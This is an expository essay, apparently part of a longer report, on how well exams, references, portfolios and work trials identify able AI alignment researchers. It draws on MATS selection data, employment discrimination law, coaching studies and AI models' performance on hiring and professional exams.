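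An accuracy of 80 per cent is also optimistic. If scores in both groups follow bell curves with the same spread, 80 per cent accuracy requires an AUC of about 0.88. An exam with an AUC of 0.63, the same as MATS's research-taste exercise, would classify about 59 per cent of each group correctly. In the pool with 100 able candidates, 14 per cent of those who passed would be able, compared with 10 per cent of everyone who took the exam.

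### Screening, ranking and certifying

Moving the pass mark reduces one kind of error and increases the other. Only the mark varies in the table, which is based on the original exam with 100 able candidates and bell-curve distributions.

| Pass mark | Able people who pass | Others who pass | Able share of those who pass | Able people who fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 95 | 436 | 18% | 5 |
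| Middle | 80 | 180 | 31% | 20 |
| Strict | 47 | 36 | 57% | 53 |

**Screening** means removing people who are clearly unprepared. The lenient mark does this well, removing 464 of the 900 others and only 5 able people. A pass is very weak evidence of ability, but that is acceptable if someone will assess the remaining 531 more carefully.

**Certifying** requires a pass to be good evidence of ability by itself, because strangers will rely on it. The exam is much worse at this. Even with the strict mark, 43 per cent of the candidates who pass aren't able, and more than half of the able ones fail. No pass mark can fix this, because the scores of able candidates overlap too much with everyone else's. The certifier would need a more accurate exam or a stronger pool of candidates.

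**Ranking** decides who gets a limited number of places. The exam must then distinguish very good candidates from good ones, when all of them may have passed easily. If the best 50 people on a multiple-choice exam all score between 92 and 96, the exam could be a decent screen, but using it to choose 10 of them would be close to choosing at random.

MATS's composite-score cutoff in 2026 wasn't a true pass mark, because it depended on how many applications mentors could read. With twice as many mentors, many of the rejected applicants would have advanced. Missing the cutoff therefore wasn't evidence of incompetence, and MATS overstated its case when it claimed that low scorers were almost never ranked.

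### Which mistake costs more?

Let *V* be the value of an able person's research and *C* the cost of supporting someone who turns out not to be able, in the same units. With the middle pass mark, 80 of the people who pass are able and 180 are not, so funding them all is worthwhile if *V* is more than 2.25 times *C*. If *V* were more than 36 times *C*, it would be worth funding even the 740 people who fail, since 20 of them are able. The exam would then be useless to a funder with enough money. The anonymous interviewee who wanted to fund anyone with aptitude who would really try was probably assuming that *V* is very large.

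Evidence on productivity gives this view some support. O'Boyle and Aguinis (2012), in *The Best and the Rest*, examined 198 samples covering 633,263 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes, and found that individual performance usually did not follow a bell curve. The data included publications by more than 25,000 researchers in over 50 fields. Under a bell curve, only about 35 of these researchers would have had ten or more publications, but far more did.

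O'Boyle and Aguinis concluded that performance follows a power law, a distribution in which a few people produce an enormous share of the total. A later critique accepted that the data were far from a bell curve but found little evidence for a power law in particular. In *Gender Productivity Gap Among Star Performers in STEM and Other Scientific Fields*, Aguinis, Ji and Joo studied publications in mathematics, genetics and two branches of psychology. They found that a power law with an exponential cutoff fit best, meaning that extremely productive people are common up to a point and then quickly become rare. For a funder, the exact curve matters less than the fact that a typical researcher's output is a poor guide to the average.

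Suppose that, of the 100 able candidates, 90 each produce 1 unit of useful research, nine each produce 10 and one produces 90. The typical able candidate produces 1 unit, but the average is 2.7. If supporting someone who isn't able costs 1 unit, a funder who uses the typical figure will decide that those who pass aren't worth funding, because 1 is less than 2.25, while a funder who uses the average will decide that they are, because 2.7 is more than 2.25.

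If the 20 able people who fail are a random selection, the field loses a fifth of its useful research on average. But there is a one-in-five chance that the most productive person fails, and that rejection alone loses a third of the total. The average loss would be larger if the exam tended to miss unusual thinkers, such as the candidate who suspected the automatic tests and got no points for it, and smaller if the strongest researchers passed easily. Nobody has the data to say which is true in alignment.

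This argument has limits. Publications aren't the same as useful research, and a person may publish a lot because they joined a large, well-funded group. If luck and position explain much of the inequality, another able person in the same post might have done nearly as well. Publication counts also can't be negative, so they leave out any harm that research does.

Bad alignment research can do harm. A careless researcher might announce a working lie detector that really measures the length of answers. Three other teams might then each spend a month building on it, and a company might use it to monitor a model that needed better supervision. The claim would be more believable if the researcher held a certificate.

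Weak researchers also use up time that money can't easily replace. MATS places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each cohort. When a cohort is full, each weak fellow takes a place that an able applicant could have had. *C* then includes the research that applicant would have done, so a high *V* is no longer a reason to be lenient, and the programme needs the best ranking of applicants it can get.

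Lenient screening therefore makes sense for cheap opportunities that don't need a mentor, such as an online course or a small grant for a month's work. A certificate that helps someone work unsupervised for a year should have a much higher pass mark, because nobody might notice that the person was wrongly passed until the year is over.

### Unequal pass rates and employment law

An exam may also exclude more people from some groups than from others. The main US law on this is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Duke Power, an electricity company, had required a high-school education or a pass on a general intelligence test for certain jobs, which disproportionately excluded Black workers. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled that employers may only use tests that are demonstrably a reasonable measure of job performance. Employers can be liable even if they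 didn't mean to discriminate, which lawyers call disparate-impact liability.

Congress wrote the rule into the statute in 1991. Under the U.S. Code's *§ 2000e–2*, a person challenging a test must show that it causes a disparity by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The employer must then show that the test is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". If the employer succeeds, the challenger can still win by identifying an equally effective alternative with less disparity that the employer refuses to adopt. The same law prohibits employers from using different pass marks for different groups to reduce the disparity.

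The *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978), adopted by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and other federal agencies, contain a rough test for a disparity. The agencies generally treat a pass rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. Suppose 44 of 200 women and 216 of 800 men pass an alignment exam. Their pass rates are 22 and 27 per cent, a ratio of 0.81, which is just above the 0.8 threshold. If four fewer women had passed, the ratio would have been 0.74, which is below it. The guidelines make allowances for small numbers, which an exam for theorists would certainly need.

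Stricter pass marks tend to lower the ratio of the lower-scoring group's pass rate to the higher-scoring group's. Suppose two groups' scores follow bell curves with the same spread and their averages differ by 0.3 standard deviations. If 90 per cent of the higher-scoring group pass, 84 per cent of the other group will too, a ratio of 0.93. If the mark is raised so that only 10 per cent of the higher-scoring group pass, the other group's pass rate falls to 5.7 per cent, a ratio of 0.57. According to the guidelines, evidence good enough for a pass-or-fail test may also not justify ranking people by their scores.

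The best-known dispute over how high to set a pass mark concerned police officers. *Brief for the United States in Opposition*, by Waxman, Lee and colleagues, describes a Philadelphia transit authority rule that applicants had to run 1.5 miles in 12 minutes. Over three years of testing, 643 of 1,080 men passed, compared with 10 of 83 women. The authority's expert had asked 20 experienced officers what the job required, and their answer equated to 15 minutes and 40 seconds. He rejected it and recommended 12 minutes. Many serving officers later failed the standard, and the authority couldn't name one of them who had been unable to do the job.

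In 1999 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that a pass mark with a discriminatory effect must measure the minimum qualifications necessary for successful performance. It sent the case, which concerned a transit authority's running test, back to the trial court, which ruled for the authority. In *Lanning v. S.E. Pennsylvania Transp. Auth* (2002), the Third Circuit accepted that the test measured those minimum qualifications. An employer can therefore defend a demanding pass mark, but doing so may take years of litigation.

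An AI company that required an alignment certificate would face the same questions. It wouldn't necessarily need proof that scores predict performance, because the guidelines also allow evidence that the exam represents important parts of the job, which a good practice analysis could help provide. The company should also have its own researchers take the exam. If a third of them failed despite doing good work, the pass mark would be hard to defend. The guidelines apply to certification only as far as equal-employment law does. Title VII mainly covers employers, employment agencies, unions and certain training programmes, so an independent funder giving grants might fall outside it.

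Federal enforcement has weakened sharply. In 2025 the EEOC told its staff to close most charges that alleged only disparate impact, according to Mondaq's *EEOC Issues Directive To Close All Pending Charges Alleging Only Disparate Impact*. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel issued *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII*, which argues that the guidelines are unconstitutional because they push employers towards decisions based on race. It also argues that aptitude tests should be presumed job-related, and that only arbitrary requirements with no plausible connection to the job should create liability.

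The opinion cites New Haven, which discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had done better. The Supreme Court ruled in 2009 that this was discrimination, since the city lacked strong evidence that it would have been liable for using the results. But Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* reports that former leaders of the agency object to the department's reliance on one justice's solo opinion in that case. They say the Court has long treated both kinds of discrimination claim as compatible.

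The opinion is the executive branch's position and doesn't bind the courts. National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026) reports that on 16 October 2026 the commission sent the White House a rule to withdraw the guidelines' advice on adverse impact and validation, planned to take effect in January 2027. The statute would stay the same, so rejected applicants could still sue. Fourteen state attorneys general have affirmed that disparate-impact liability remains enforceable, and Illinois will write it more broadly into its employment law from June 2027.

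## Coaching, cheating and answers written by AI

The first people to take a new exam have little to prepare from. If the certificate starts to influence who gets funding, later candidates will collect old questions, pay tutors and ask AI systems for help. The exam may then measure something different from what it measured in trials, even if its questions haven't changed.

### How much coaching helps

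For decades, companies have sold coaching for the SAT, a test that many American universities use in admissions. Education Week (2011) reports that Derek Briggs, an education researcher, examined three national data sets and found that commercial coaching added about 30 points on a 1,600-point scale. That is much less than some companies claim. Scores have a standard deviation of roughly 200 points, so the gain is about 0.15 standard deviations. Raw gains look bigger partly because students tend to score higher when they retake the test, even without coaching. *The Effect of Admissions Test Preparation* also warns that students who choose coaching may differ from the rest in ways that affect their scores.

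Experiments on a wider range of tests show a somewhat larger effect. *The Impact of Test Preparation on Performance of Large-Scale Educational Tests* (Hao, Baird and colleagues, 2025) combined 28 studies and found an average gain of 0.26 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.10 to 0.42. For college admissions tests alone the gain was 0.14, which could be due to chance. If 27 per cent of candidates would normally pass an exam, coaching that produced a gain of 0.26 would raise the pass rate to about 36 per cent.

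Preparation courses that focused on the tested content, or drilled students on the questions themselves, raised scores by about a third of a standard deviation. Courses on broader knowledge and skills had no detectable effect, though only seven studies looked at them. A candidate with three weeks before an alignment exam would probably score higher by practising old questions than by doing research.

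### When a higher score means more ability

*Teaching to the test* (Trenkic and Hu, 2021) tested whether coached students had learned anything beyond the exam. The study followed 89 Chinese speakers in Shanghai. Of these, 45 took a four-week course for IELTS, an English test that universities use for admissions, and the other 44 did no preparation. The course spent 18 hours on each of the test's four parts, using past papers and a collection of recent topics that candidates and tutors had compiled.

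The coached group gained half a band more than the others on the test's nine-band scale. Universities usually ask for a score between 6 and 7, so half a band can turn a rejection into an offer. But the coached group did no better than the others on three further measures of English, including a vocabulary test. The students weren't assigned at random, and the comparison group was mostly the coached students' friends, but both groups had performed similarly on those measures at the start. Four studies in Hao and colleagues' review also measured gains on other tests. The average gain was only 0.06, but four studies are too few to be conclusive.

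Trenkic and Hu distinguish three ways in which preparation can raise a score, and all three could occur in an alignment exam. Someone who spends a year running experiments, and learns to check whether a lie detector is really measuring length, has become a better researcher and deserves the higher score. An engineer who spends an hour learning how the exam's software works hasn't improved at research, but her new score is more accurate because she no longer loses marks to unfamiliar buttons. A third candidate, who memorises the advice "always say that length might explain the result", gets the marks without understanding the problem, so his score is less accurate.

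A certifier could check for the last kind of gain by adding a few unscored questions each year in a format that no course has covered. If scores rise on the familiar questions but not on the new ones, most of the rise is probably due to coaching. Other research on international students found that IELTS scores still predicted their university grades despite coaching, because the inflation was small. Coaching might inflate scores more on an alignment exam, though, since it would have few questions and many of its candidates would know one another.

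### AI use in the MATS test

A coached candidate must at least learn a test-taking trick, but an applicant who pastes the question into a chatbot can get a high score without learning anything.

MATS labelled 24 of the 393 people who took its 2026 research-taste exercise as having misused AI tools. Their average score was 64.2, almost the same as the 64.4 average for the 55 people in the top tier. Mentors still ranked three of the 24, or 12 per cent, the same share as in the lowest tier.

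MATS takes this as a sign that mentors disregarded good scores when they had evidence of misuse. That is plausible for the applicants it caught, but nobody knows how many others used AI undetected. If MATS caught half of them, another 24 are still counted as honest, and if they scored as well as those it caught, they could make up a large part of the top tier. The exercise's modest success at predicting mentors' choices would then partly reflect which applicants hid their AI use well.

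MATS doesn't explain how it identified the 24, so some of them may also be innocent. A detector that wrongly flagged 2 per cent of honest answers would flag seven or eight innocent people in a group this size. Experienced readers may not be much better than software at spotting AI-written text, since the selectors in the TASTE experiment missed both AI-written proposals.

### Anthropic's take-home test

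Programming tests can have an exact score, which makes it easier to see when AI has caught up. Since early 2024, Anthropic has used a take-home test to hire performance engineers, who make AI models run faster on specialised chips. Candidates receive a slow program for a simulated chip and rewrite it to finish in as few clock cycles as possible. They may use AI, as they would at work. Tristan Hume's *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* (January 2026) describes how he had to keep redesigning the test because of Anthropic's own Claude models.

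| Version | Time limit | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 hours | Claude Opus 4 beat almost all human applicants |
| Second | 2 hours | Claude Opus 4.5 reached the pass mark in under an hour and matched the best human score in two |
| Harder task from Hume's own work | Never used | Claude Opus 4.5 solved it when given longer to think |
| Unusual programming puzzles | Not stated | Claude Opus 4.5 failed the first puzzle Hume tried |

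More than 1,000 people completed the test, and dozens of them now work at Anthropic. Even before Opus 4, Hume estimated that over half the candidates would have done better by handing the whole task to Claude.

The second version failed, though Claude Opus 4.5 at first stopped early because it had concluded, as most people do, that the chip's memory speed ruled out further improvement. When Hume told it how few cycles were possible, it found the trick. A candidate who suspected that there was a better solution could therefore still have contributed something, but not if the exam question stated the achievable score.

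Humans kept an advantage when they had more time. Claude Opus 4.5's solution took 1,790 cycles in an ordinary session, about the same as the best human solution written in two hours, and 1,487 after eleven and a half hours with extra computing power. An improved setup later reduced this to 1,363. The fastest human solution, written with no time limit, was substantially faster. Exam designers can make little use of this advantage, because few candidates can take a week off work for an exam.

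Hume didn't want to ban AI. A ban would have been hard to enforce, and he thought that people who still contribute at work should be able to show that while using AI. He also rejected requiring candidates to beat Claude by a wide margin. People spend about half of the two-hour test understanding the problem, and by then Claude is far ahead, so the best strategy might be to let Claude work and watch.

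Hume's solution was to make the test less like the job. The new puzzles use a tiny set of instructions that hardly anyone programs with, so Claude's training included little code like it. Candidates get no debugging tools and must decide whether building some is worth the time. Hume is fairly happy with the result but misses the realism. In Messick's terms, the puzzles leave out more of the job than the original test did, and they give candidates who enjoy strange puzzles an advantage that may not carry over to the job.

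The evidence that either version works is mostly anecdotal. The best scorer in the first batch soon worked around a bug that was blocking a launch, and several of the strongest engineers came straight from undergraduate degrees. Hume reports that scores on the new version correlate well with the quality of candidates' earlier work, but gives no figure. Anthropic has since released stronger models, including Claude Opus 5, so the puzzles may already need replacing.

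### Models on professional exams

Language models now pass many professional exams. The Chartered Financial Analyst (CFA) qualification for investment professionals has three levels, and in 2023 ChatGPT failed the first two. *Reasoning Models Ace the CFA Exams* (Patel, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested six newer models on 980 mock questions, and all six passed every level. The best scores were 97.6 per cent on Level I, 94.3 per cent on Level II and 92 per cent on the written part of Level III. A language model marked the written answers and may have been too generous to long ones. For comparison, half of the 11,269 people who took the real Level III exam in February 2026 passed (CFA Institute, 2026).

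Exams in other professions have produced similar results. *Can Language Models Pass Software Testing Certification Exams?* reports that two of the 60 models tested scored at least 65 per cent on all 30 exams. The best models did worse when researchers reworded the questions, so some of their success may have come from memory. *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models* (García-Hidalgo, 2026) reports that the best model scored 94.8 per cent on Spain's January 2026 exams for specialist training in medicine, nursing, psychology and pharmacy.

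Models' scores vary more on written legal exams. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) reports scores between 8 and 20 out of 30 for eight models on Thai bar essays, where the usual pass mark is 15. On German public-law essays, *GPBam* (2026) reports a median score of 30 out of 100 across 32 models, but Claude Opus 5 scored 76. The top score matters more to an examiner than the median, because a candidate who cheats will use the best model available.

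The exams can still be good tests of people, provided that candidates answer the questions themselves. García-Hidalgo found a correlation of only 0.40 between how difficult questions were for people and how difficult they were for models. A person who answers a hard question correctly has probably studied the subject, but that inference doesn't apply to a model.

### Four responses

A certifier can try to stop candidates from using AI, question them about their work, or let everyone use AI and change the task. The table gives a rough judgement of what each option would test in alignment.

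| Response | What it mainly tests | What it misses or adds |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised sitting without AI | Unaided knowledge and reasoning | Misses long projects and skill with AI tools |
| Oral defence of a take-home task | Understanding of the submitted work | Can't show whose ideas they were; adds nerves and fluency |
| Live research discussion | Reasoning about an unfamiliar result | Misses slow work; favours quick talkers |
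| Exam with AI tools | Directing AI and checking its results | May mostly measure the AI |

Supervision is the most familiar option. For its Level I exam in November 2025, the CFA Institute used 518 supervised venues in 415 cities. Spreading 1,000 alignment candidates over that many venues would put about two in each, so a small certifier would have to rent seats in someone else's test centres. Candidates would also be limited to a few hours, and the experimental researcher, who didn't find the flaw in her data until Wednesday, would have run out of time before finding it.

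An oral defence makes longer tasks possible again. An examiner might ask why the candidate rebuilt the data or what result would have made her stop. A candidate who submitted an AI's answer without reading it would struggle, but one who studied the answer all evening might do well, and would have learned a fair amount. If two examiners spent half an hour with each candidate, 1,000 candidates would take 1,000 hours of examiners' time.

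In a live discussion, the examiner can introduce new results partway through. The candidate might learn that the lie detector fails whenever a true answer is short, and have to decide what to try next. This is close to a weekly meeting with a mentor, and it is harder to rehearse. But if the discussion differs for each candidate, the marks are hard to compare. Giving everyone the same results and follow-up questions would make it a structured interview, the method with the best record in ordinary hiring. Over video, a candidate could still read suggestions from a second screen, so the discussion may need supervision too.

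Allowing AI tools would shift the exam towards the work that people still do themselves. Hume says that Anthropic's performance engineers now spend much of their time on difficult debugging, designing systems and working out how to verify results. Alignment researchers who delegate their programming need much the same skills. An exam could give every candidate the same AI model, an AI-written report claiming that a new lie detector works, the data behind it, and three hours to decide whether to believe the report. The certifier would first have to run the best models on the task, because if a model can find the fault in the report without help, the task is no longer a good test of the candidate.

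Combining two kinds of test seems best. A short supervised written exam could check basic knowledge, and a task done with AI tools, followed by a discussion, could check judgement. The certifier would still need new tasks almost as often as AI companies release new models.

### Does everyone just spend more?

Even an exam that nobody can cheat on might be wasteful. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, has argued that when a job requires a credential that is scarce or hard to get, candidates can use up the job's whole surplus value competing for the credential, even if it is worth less than that to the employer.

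Suppose 200 people compete with equal chances for ten posts, each worth $30,000 more to a candidate than their next best option. Each person has a 1 in 20 chance, so they could reasonably spend up to $1,500 on fees, tutoring and unpaid time. If everyone spent that much, the total would be $300,000, which is all the extra value of the ten posts. If they all took the same course and improved by the same amount, the employer would still rank them in the same order.

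Candidates already spend a lot of time trying to qualify for jobs. A doctorate takes years, and many people start one partly to become employable. If each of the 804 people who reached the last stage of MATS's 2026 round spent ten hours on it, that would add up to more than four years of full-time work. A single exam result that twenty employers accept could replace many separate applications. If the pass mark is fixed, one person's pass doesn't reduce anyone else's chance of passing. Money spent on preparation isn't wasted if people learn something they need for the job, although the coaching studies suggest that quick preparation often doesn't teach them that.

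This reply depends on employers dropping some of their existing requirements. If they keep asking for papers, references and a take-home task, the exam adds an expense. So the objection is fairly weak against a cheap, optional exam but much stronger against one that every funder requires.

### Will people learn to please the examiners?

Researchers may also aim for work that examiners recognise as good, which may differ from good work. In an online discussion of the field's status hierarchy, one participant described how this could reinforce itself. Respected researchers decide what counts as good research, and newcomers gain respect by doing that kind of research and sharing the respected researchers' beliefs. The participant suspected that the field would have achieved more before 2022 if its idea of good research had been better calibrated or just broader.

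A simple model shows how fast this could happen. Suppose 60 per cent of examiners prefer experiments and 40 per cent prefer theory, and new candidates choose between the two in the same proportions. Each candidate's chance of passing is proportional to the share of examiners who prefer their approach, and those who pass become the next examiners. Even if theory is just as valuable, the experimentalists' share rises to 69 per cent after one round, 84 per cent after two and 96 per cent after three. Real examiners serve for longer and often respect work unlike their own, so the change would be slower, but the direction is plausible.

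Defenders of an exam can point out that mentors and referees already reward work they like. An exam could be fairer, because its markers don't need to know who wrote an answer. The same participant suggested competitions in which assessors compare two anonymous proposals point by point and ask which deals better with each possible safety problem. Anonymity would stop assessors from favouring famous candidates, but it wouldn't help a candidate whose approach all the assessors dislike.

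A better reply is to base some of the marks on experimental results. A certifier could collect 30 experiments that laboratories have run but not yet published, describe them to candidates, and ask for the probability that each one worked. The usual penalty is the squared error, so a candidate who answers 80 per cent loses 0.04 points if the experiment worked and 0.64 if it didn't. A candidate who correctly predicts that a fashionable method will fail can then score well even if the examiners expected it to work.

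Such questions would test forecasting, which is only part of research, and somebody would still have to choose the experiments. They also wouldn't work for the theorist who works on switching AI systems off, because no experiment can show whether his definition is worth pursuing. His mark would still depend on the examiners' opinion of it.

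## Portfolios, references and trial research in place of an exam

A funder who doubts that an exam can identify good researchers can ask people who have already worked with the candidate. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about what AI safety organisations look for. They gave more weight to having worked with someone, or to a strong endorsement from a colleague whose judgement they trusted, than to credentials, interviews or publications. MATS attributes this to a shortage of senior researchers, which means an organisation can't risk hiring someone who turns out to need close supervision. These are impressions from organisations that MATS chose, and MATS runs a programme that produces such endorsements, but the finding matches a complaint applicants have made for years.

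### References

Applicants to MATS in summer 2026 could name two referees, and a language model sorted the referees by where they worked. MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* compares the share of applicants whom mentors ranked, with and without each type of referee. MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* does the same for mentors' ratings of 86 fellows in the previous cohort. The table shows five of the referee types.

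| Referee's field | Applicants with one | Ranked, with / without | Fellows with one | Average rating, with / without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety organisation | 250 | 19.6% / 7.2% | 32 | 7.65 / 7.31 |
| Academic AI | 772 | 11.3% / 7.1% | 40 | 7.18 / 7.67 |
| AI industry | 324 | 10.2% / 8.3% | 21 | 7.19 / 7.52 |
| Other academic science | 444 | 9.7% / 8.3% | 9 | 7.90 / 7.38 |
| Other industry | 296 | 4.4% / 9.2% | 5 | 7.15 / 7.46 |

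Applicants with a referee from an AI safety organisation were nearly three times as likely to be wanted by a mentor. Among empirical applicants in the last stage, the number and type of references together had an AUC of 0.63, the same as the research-taste exercise. But mentors read the references before choosing, so this is as circular as the result for coding scores. People who know someone at a safety organisation have usually done some work in the field, which mentors would value anyway.

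The link with performance is weaker. Fellows with a safety referee were rated 0.33 points higher on average. If ratings varied as much as in the previous cohort, the 95 per cent interval for that difference is about −0.1 to +0.7. Among the 59 fellows who also had reviewers' scores, knowing whether they had a safety referee didn't improve the prediction at all, perhaps because reviewers had already scored applicants' motivation. Fellows with an academic AI referee were rated lower, and the gap was larger. That may be another side effect of admissions, if an impressive academic record got some people in despite weaknesses that mentors later noticed.

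MATS still recommends making it more obvious to reviewers which applicants have a safety referee, which seems unwise because it would mostly help people who already have connections. Only 11 per cent of applicants had such a referee, and 140 of the 189 people whom mentors ranked did not. The engineer in Seoul who learned the subject from papers would probably name her manager, and if she doesn't work in AI, that puts her in the category with the lowest success rate. A commenter on *New talent is coming to AI safety* blames part of this problem on recruiters who have no clear description of the skills they want and so favour people they already know.

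The employers whom MATS interviewed had little use for ordinary academic references, since "every professor says their students are brilliant". They wanted calibrated references from researchers who have supervised enough people to compare them. They suggested that each fellow should leave with a structured evaluation of research taste, speed, communication and independence. This would help, but mentors' existing ratings on four headings mostly reflect one overall impression, and ratings on new headings might do the same. It may be better to ask where the fellow ranks among everyone the mentor has supervised. Mentors who give everyone a 7 or an 8 would then have to distinguish between fellows, though few would like telling an employer that someone ranked last.

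### Published work and portfolios

A stranger can judge a paper without knowing the author, so publications should be fairer than references. In MATS's data, reviewers' scores for publication record best predicted who would publish again. MATS calls these scores its most consistent signal and recommends keeping them. The evidence is thin, because MATS had the scores for only two cohorts and the analysis covered just 23 fellows who had published. The result is also unsurprising, since someone who has already written a paper knows how to write another. No feature of applications strongly predicted mentors' ratings in all three cohorts MATS examined.

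Counting papers can't rank most fellows either, because the median fellow had one or two papers in six of the nine groups that MATS tracked. The NeurIPS experiments showed that whether a paper gets into a good conference depends partly on luck. *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* (LawrenceC, 2023) mentions a paper from Redwood Research, a safety organisation, that received scores of 3, 5 and 9 from its first reviewers.

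A paper with several authors also doesn't show who did what. Suppose a mentor proposes testing a lie detector, one fellow runs the experiments, and a second fellow notices that the false answers are all shorter. All three names go on the paper, but only the second fellow showed the habit that a funder might care about most. If credit were divided equally, someone with three papers by six authors each would get half a paper's credit, less than someone who wrote one weak paper alone. Giving every author full credit would let six people each claim a paper from one project. In machine learning the first author has usually done the most work, but authors often share first place, and mathematicians traditionally list names alphabetically. One applicant to MATS was joint first author of two mathematics papers and suspected that a famous co-author on one of them had helped the application, though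 the co-author's fame is no evidence of who found the proof.

A portfolio can deal with some of this. An applicant might submit three pieces of work, which could include code or blog posts, each with a note explaining which decisions were theirs and which attempts failed. Three different projects also give a better idea of someone's general ability than one lucky project does. American clinical ethicists experimented with judging portfolios before they had an exam. If two researchers each spend 45 minutes on every piece, they spend four and a half hours between them per applicant, three times as long as marking the take-home task takes. Checking the notes would mean asking the co-authors, which amounts to taking up references again.

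Portfolios favour people who have had time to do research, and they disadvantage anyone who, like the interviewee from EleutherAI, keeps results private for safety reasons. Well-written blog posts are also weaker evidence of ability now that an AI model can draft them.

### Proposals and interviews

Applicants with no record in the field depend more on proposals and interviews. Two people have described applying to MATS in detail. Both received offers, and rejected applicants are probably less likely to write about the process, so these two accounts are only illustrations.

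The applicant with the two mathematics papers had no machine-learning experience on their CV when they applied in 2026. They scored 435 out of 600 on the coding test, which seemed low compared with the scores other people had posted online. Eight of the nine streams they applied to turned them down. The ninth, run by OpenAI's safety team, gave them a 25-minute interview, for which they presented a paper they had received the day before. It then offered them a place, although OpenAI had previously rejected them for its own safety fellowship. The applicant thought they got the interview because of a detailed research proposal.

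The other applied in 2024 after working on a benchmark of dangerous knowledge in AI models and at METR, an organisation that measures what models can do. They received 12 interview invitations and five offers. Only three of the invitations came from the 13 mentors whose written questions they had answered, so their record apparently mattered more than those answers. Mentors were most interested in the two earlier projects.

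Eight rejections and one acceptance could mean that the decisions are mostly noise. If nine streams decide independently and each has a 10 per cent chance of accepting someone, they get in 61 per cent of the time, against 27 per cent with only three applications. Persistence would then matter a great deal. But MATS tells applicants that applying to more streams doesn't improve their chances much, which suggests that streams agree more than this calculation assumes, or that people write worse applications when they write many. Alternatively, OpenAI's team may have wanted something the other eight didn't.

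The interviews were far less structured than the ones that do best in studies of ordinary hiring. Most of the 2024 applicant's interviews lasted 15 to 30 minutes. Some mentors wanted to brainstorm research ideas, while others asked nothing and offered to answer questions. LawrenceC points out that the time of day or having recently solved a similar problem can change how well someone does. A Berkeley safety centre rejected Scott Emmons as an intern, and he later became a doctoral student there. He told LawrenceC that he doesn't shine in interviews that require solving problems on the spot.

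One anonymous senior researcher tried to measure how reliable first impressions are. The researcher listed 60 junior people they had met before 2021 and scored out of 10 how promising each had seemed then and seemed now. The average change was only 0.05, but the changes had a standard deviation of 1.37. The two people who now looked best had at first seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average".

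How bad this is depends on how much the scores varied between people. If both sets of scores have a standard deviation of *s*, and the changes have a standard deviation of *d*, the correlation between the two sets is 1 − *d*²/(2*s*²). Most of the scores were between 5 and 8, which is compatible with an *s* from about 1 to 1.5, so the correlation would be between 0.06 and 0.58. The researcher also reconstructed the first scores from memory, already knowing how people had turned out, which probably makes the impressions look more accurate than they were.

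### Months of observed research

A mentor who meets the experimental researcher every week for three months can see whether she goes back to read her model's answers without being told to, what she does when the corrected result is weaker, and how she handles later problems. Even a good take-home task leaves out much of this. These observations bear directly on the hardest inference in Kane's chain, from test performance to performance at work, because the mentor is assessing actual research work.

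But longer observation doesn't remove the mentor's personal preferences. The reliability of 0.52 for one supervisor's ratings comes from ordinary jobs, where supervisors have often watched people for months or years. By the Spearman–Brown formula, adding a second, independent supervisor's ratings would raise it to about 0.68. A programme might therefore learn more by having another researcher follow each project than by making the projects longer.

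Conditions during a trial matter too. Beth Barnes, who at the time led a team that evaluated AI models, told LawrenceC that she felt very uncertain about most hiring decisions, even after extended work trials. She mainly wanted to know how fast candidates would improve, which was harder to judge than their current ability. Their results in the trials seemed to depend heavily on whether they came to the office and how much attention she had given them. Barnes had spent most of one research internship stuck on a bug she had introduced at the start, and had concluded that she wasn't suited to technical research.

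Employers disagree about how long trials should be. Some told MATS that three months is often not enough to distinguish an independent researcher from someone who works well under close supervision. Others proposed four-week trials, which they thought would let them assess four or five times as many people. Cutting three months to four weeks only makes room for about three times as many, so each person would presumably get less attention as well. Four weeks could show whether someone works well with a particular team, but it would be too short to find out whether the experimental researcher was right to spend another month on her weaker result.

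Suppose a three-month trial costs $30,000 in living expenses, computing and office space, and takes two hours of a mentor's time each week. Assessing 1,000 candidates this way would cost $30 million and take 24,000 hours of mentoring, or about 12 years of full-time work for one senior researcher. Marking the take-home task for the same number took nine months. Unlike an exam, a trial also produces research, which can offset some of the cost to a funder. But nobody could offer a trial to every applicant, so someone would still have to choose who gets one, using the same tests, references and proposals.

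Trials also exclude people who can't rearrange their lives. The applicant accepted into OpenAI's stream had a few days to decide, then cancelled their housing and gave up a place on a master's course. Someone with a mortgage or a small child would find that harder. SPAR, a remote programme that allows part-time work, accepted about 300 people in one 2025 round, about three times as many as MATS. It can take so many partly because it pays no stipends, which makes it harder for people without savings to take part.

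### Fellowships as credentials

When a fellowship rejects more than nine applicants in ten, employers can treat admission as a sign of quality. MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)* summarises a voluntary 2025 survey answered by 123 alumni, most of whom worked at AI safety organisations. They were more likely to say that MATS had helped them through connections and a stronger CV than through new skills, which suggests that it worked largely as a credential.

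The survey probably overstates how well MATS alumni have done, because those who have done well have more reason to reply. MATS treats the results as an upper bound. In an earlier survey, reported in *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024), 46 per cent of alumni from the first four programmes replied, and 78 per cent of these were working on alignment. The true figure for all alumni could be anywhere from 36 per cent, if none of the non-respondents were working on alignment, to 90 per cent, if all of them were.

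Even a complete survey wouldn't show how much the fellowship had helped, since MATS picks people who would probably have done well without it. An evaluation specialist who looked at 17 AI safety talent programmes in 2026 found none that had published results for rejected applicants. MATS could compare the 63 people on its 2026 waiting list with the 63 who only just received offers. Both groups are small, so the difference in how many later work in the field would have a margin of error of about 17 percentage points, and some people on the list will have joined MATS later or gone to similar programmes. The comparison would still be worth making, because if the two groups fared equally well, employers would have little reason to prefer applicants who narrowly got in.

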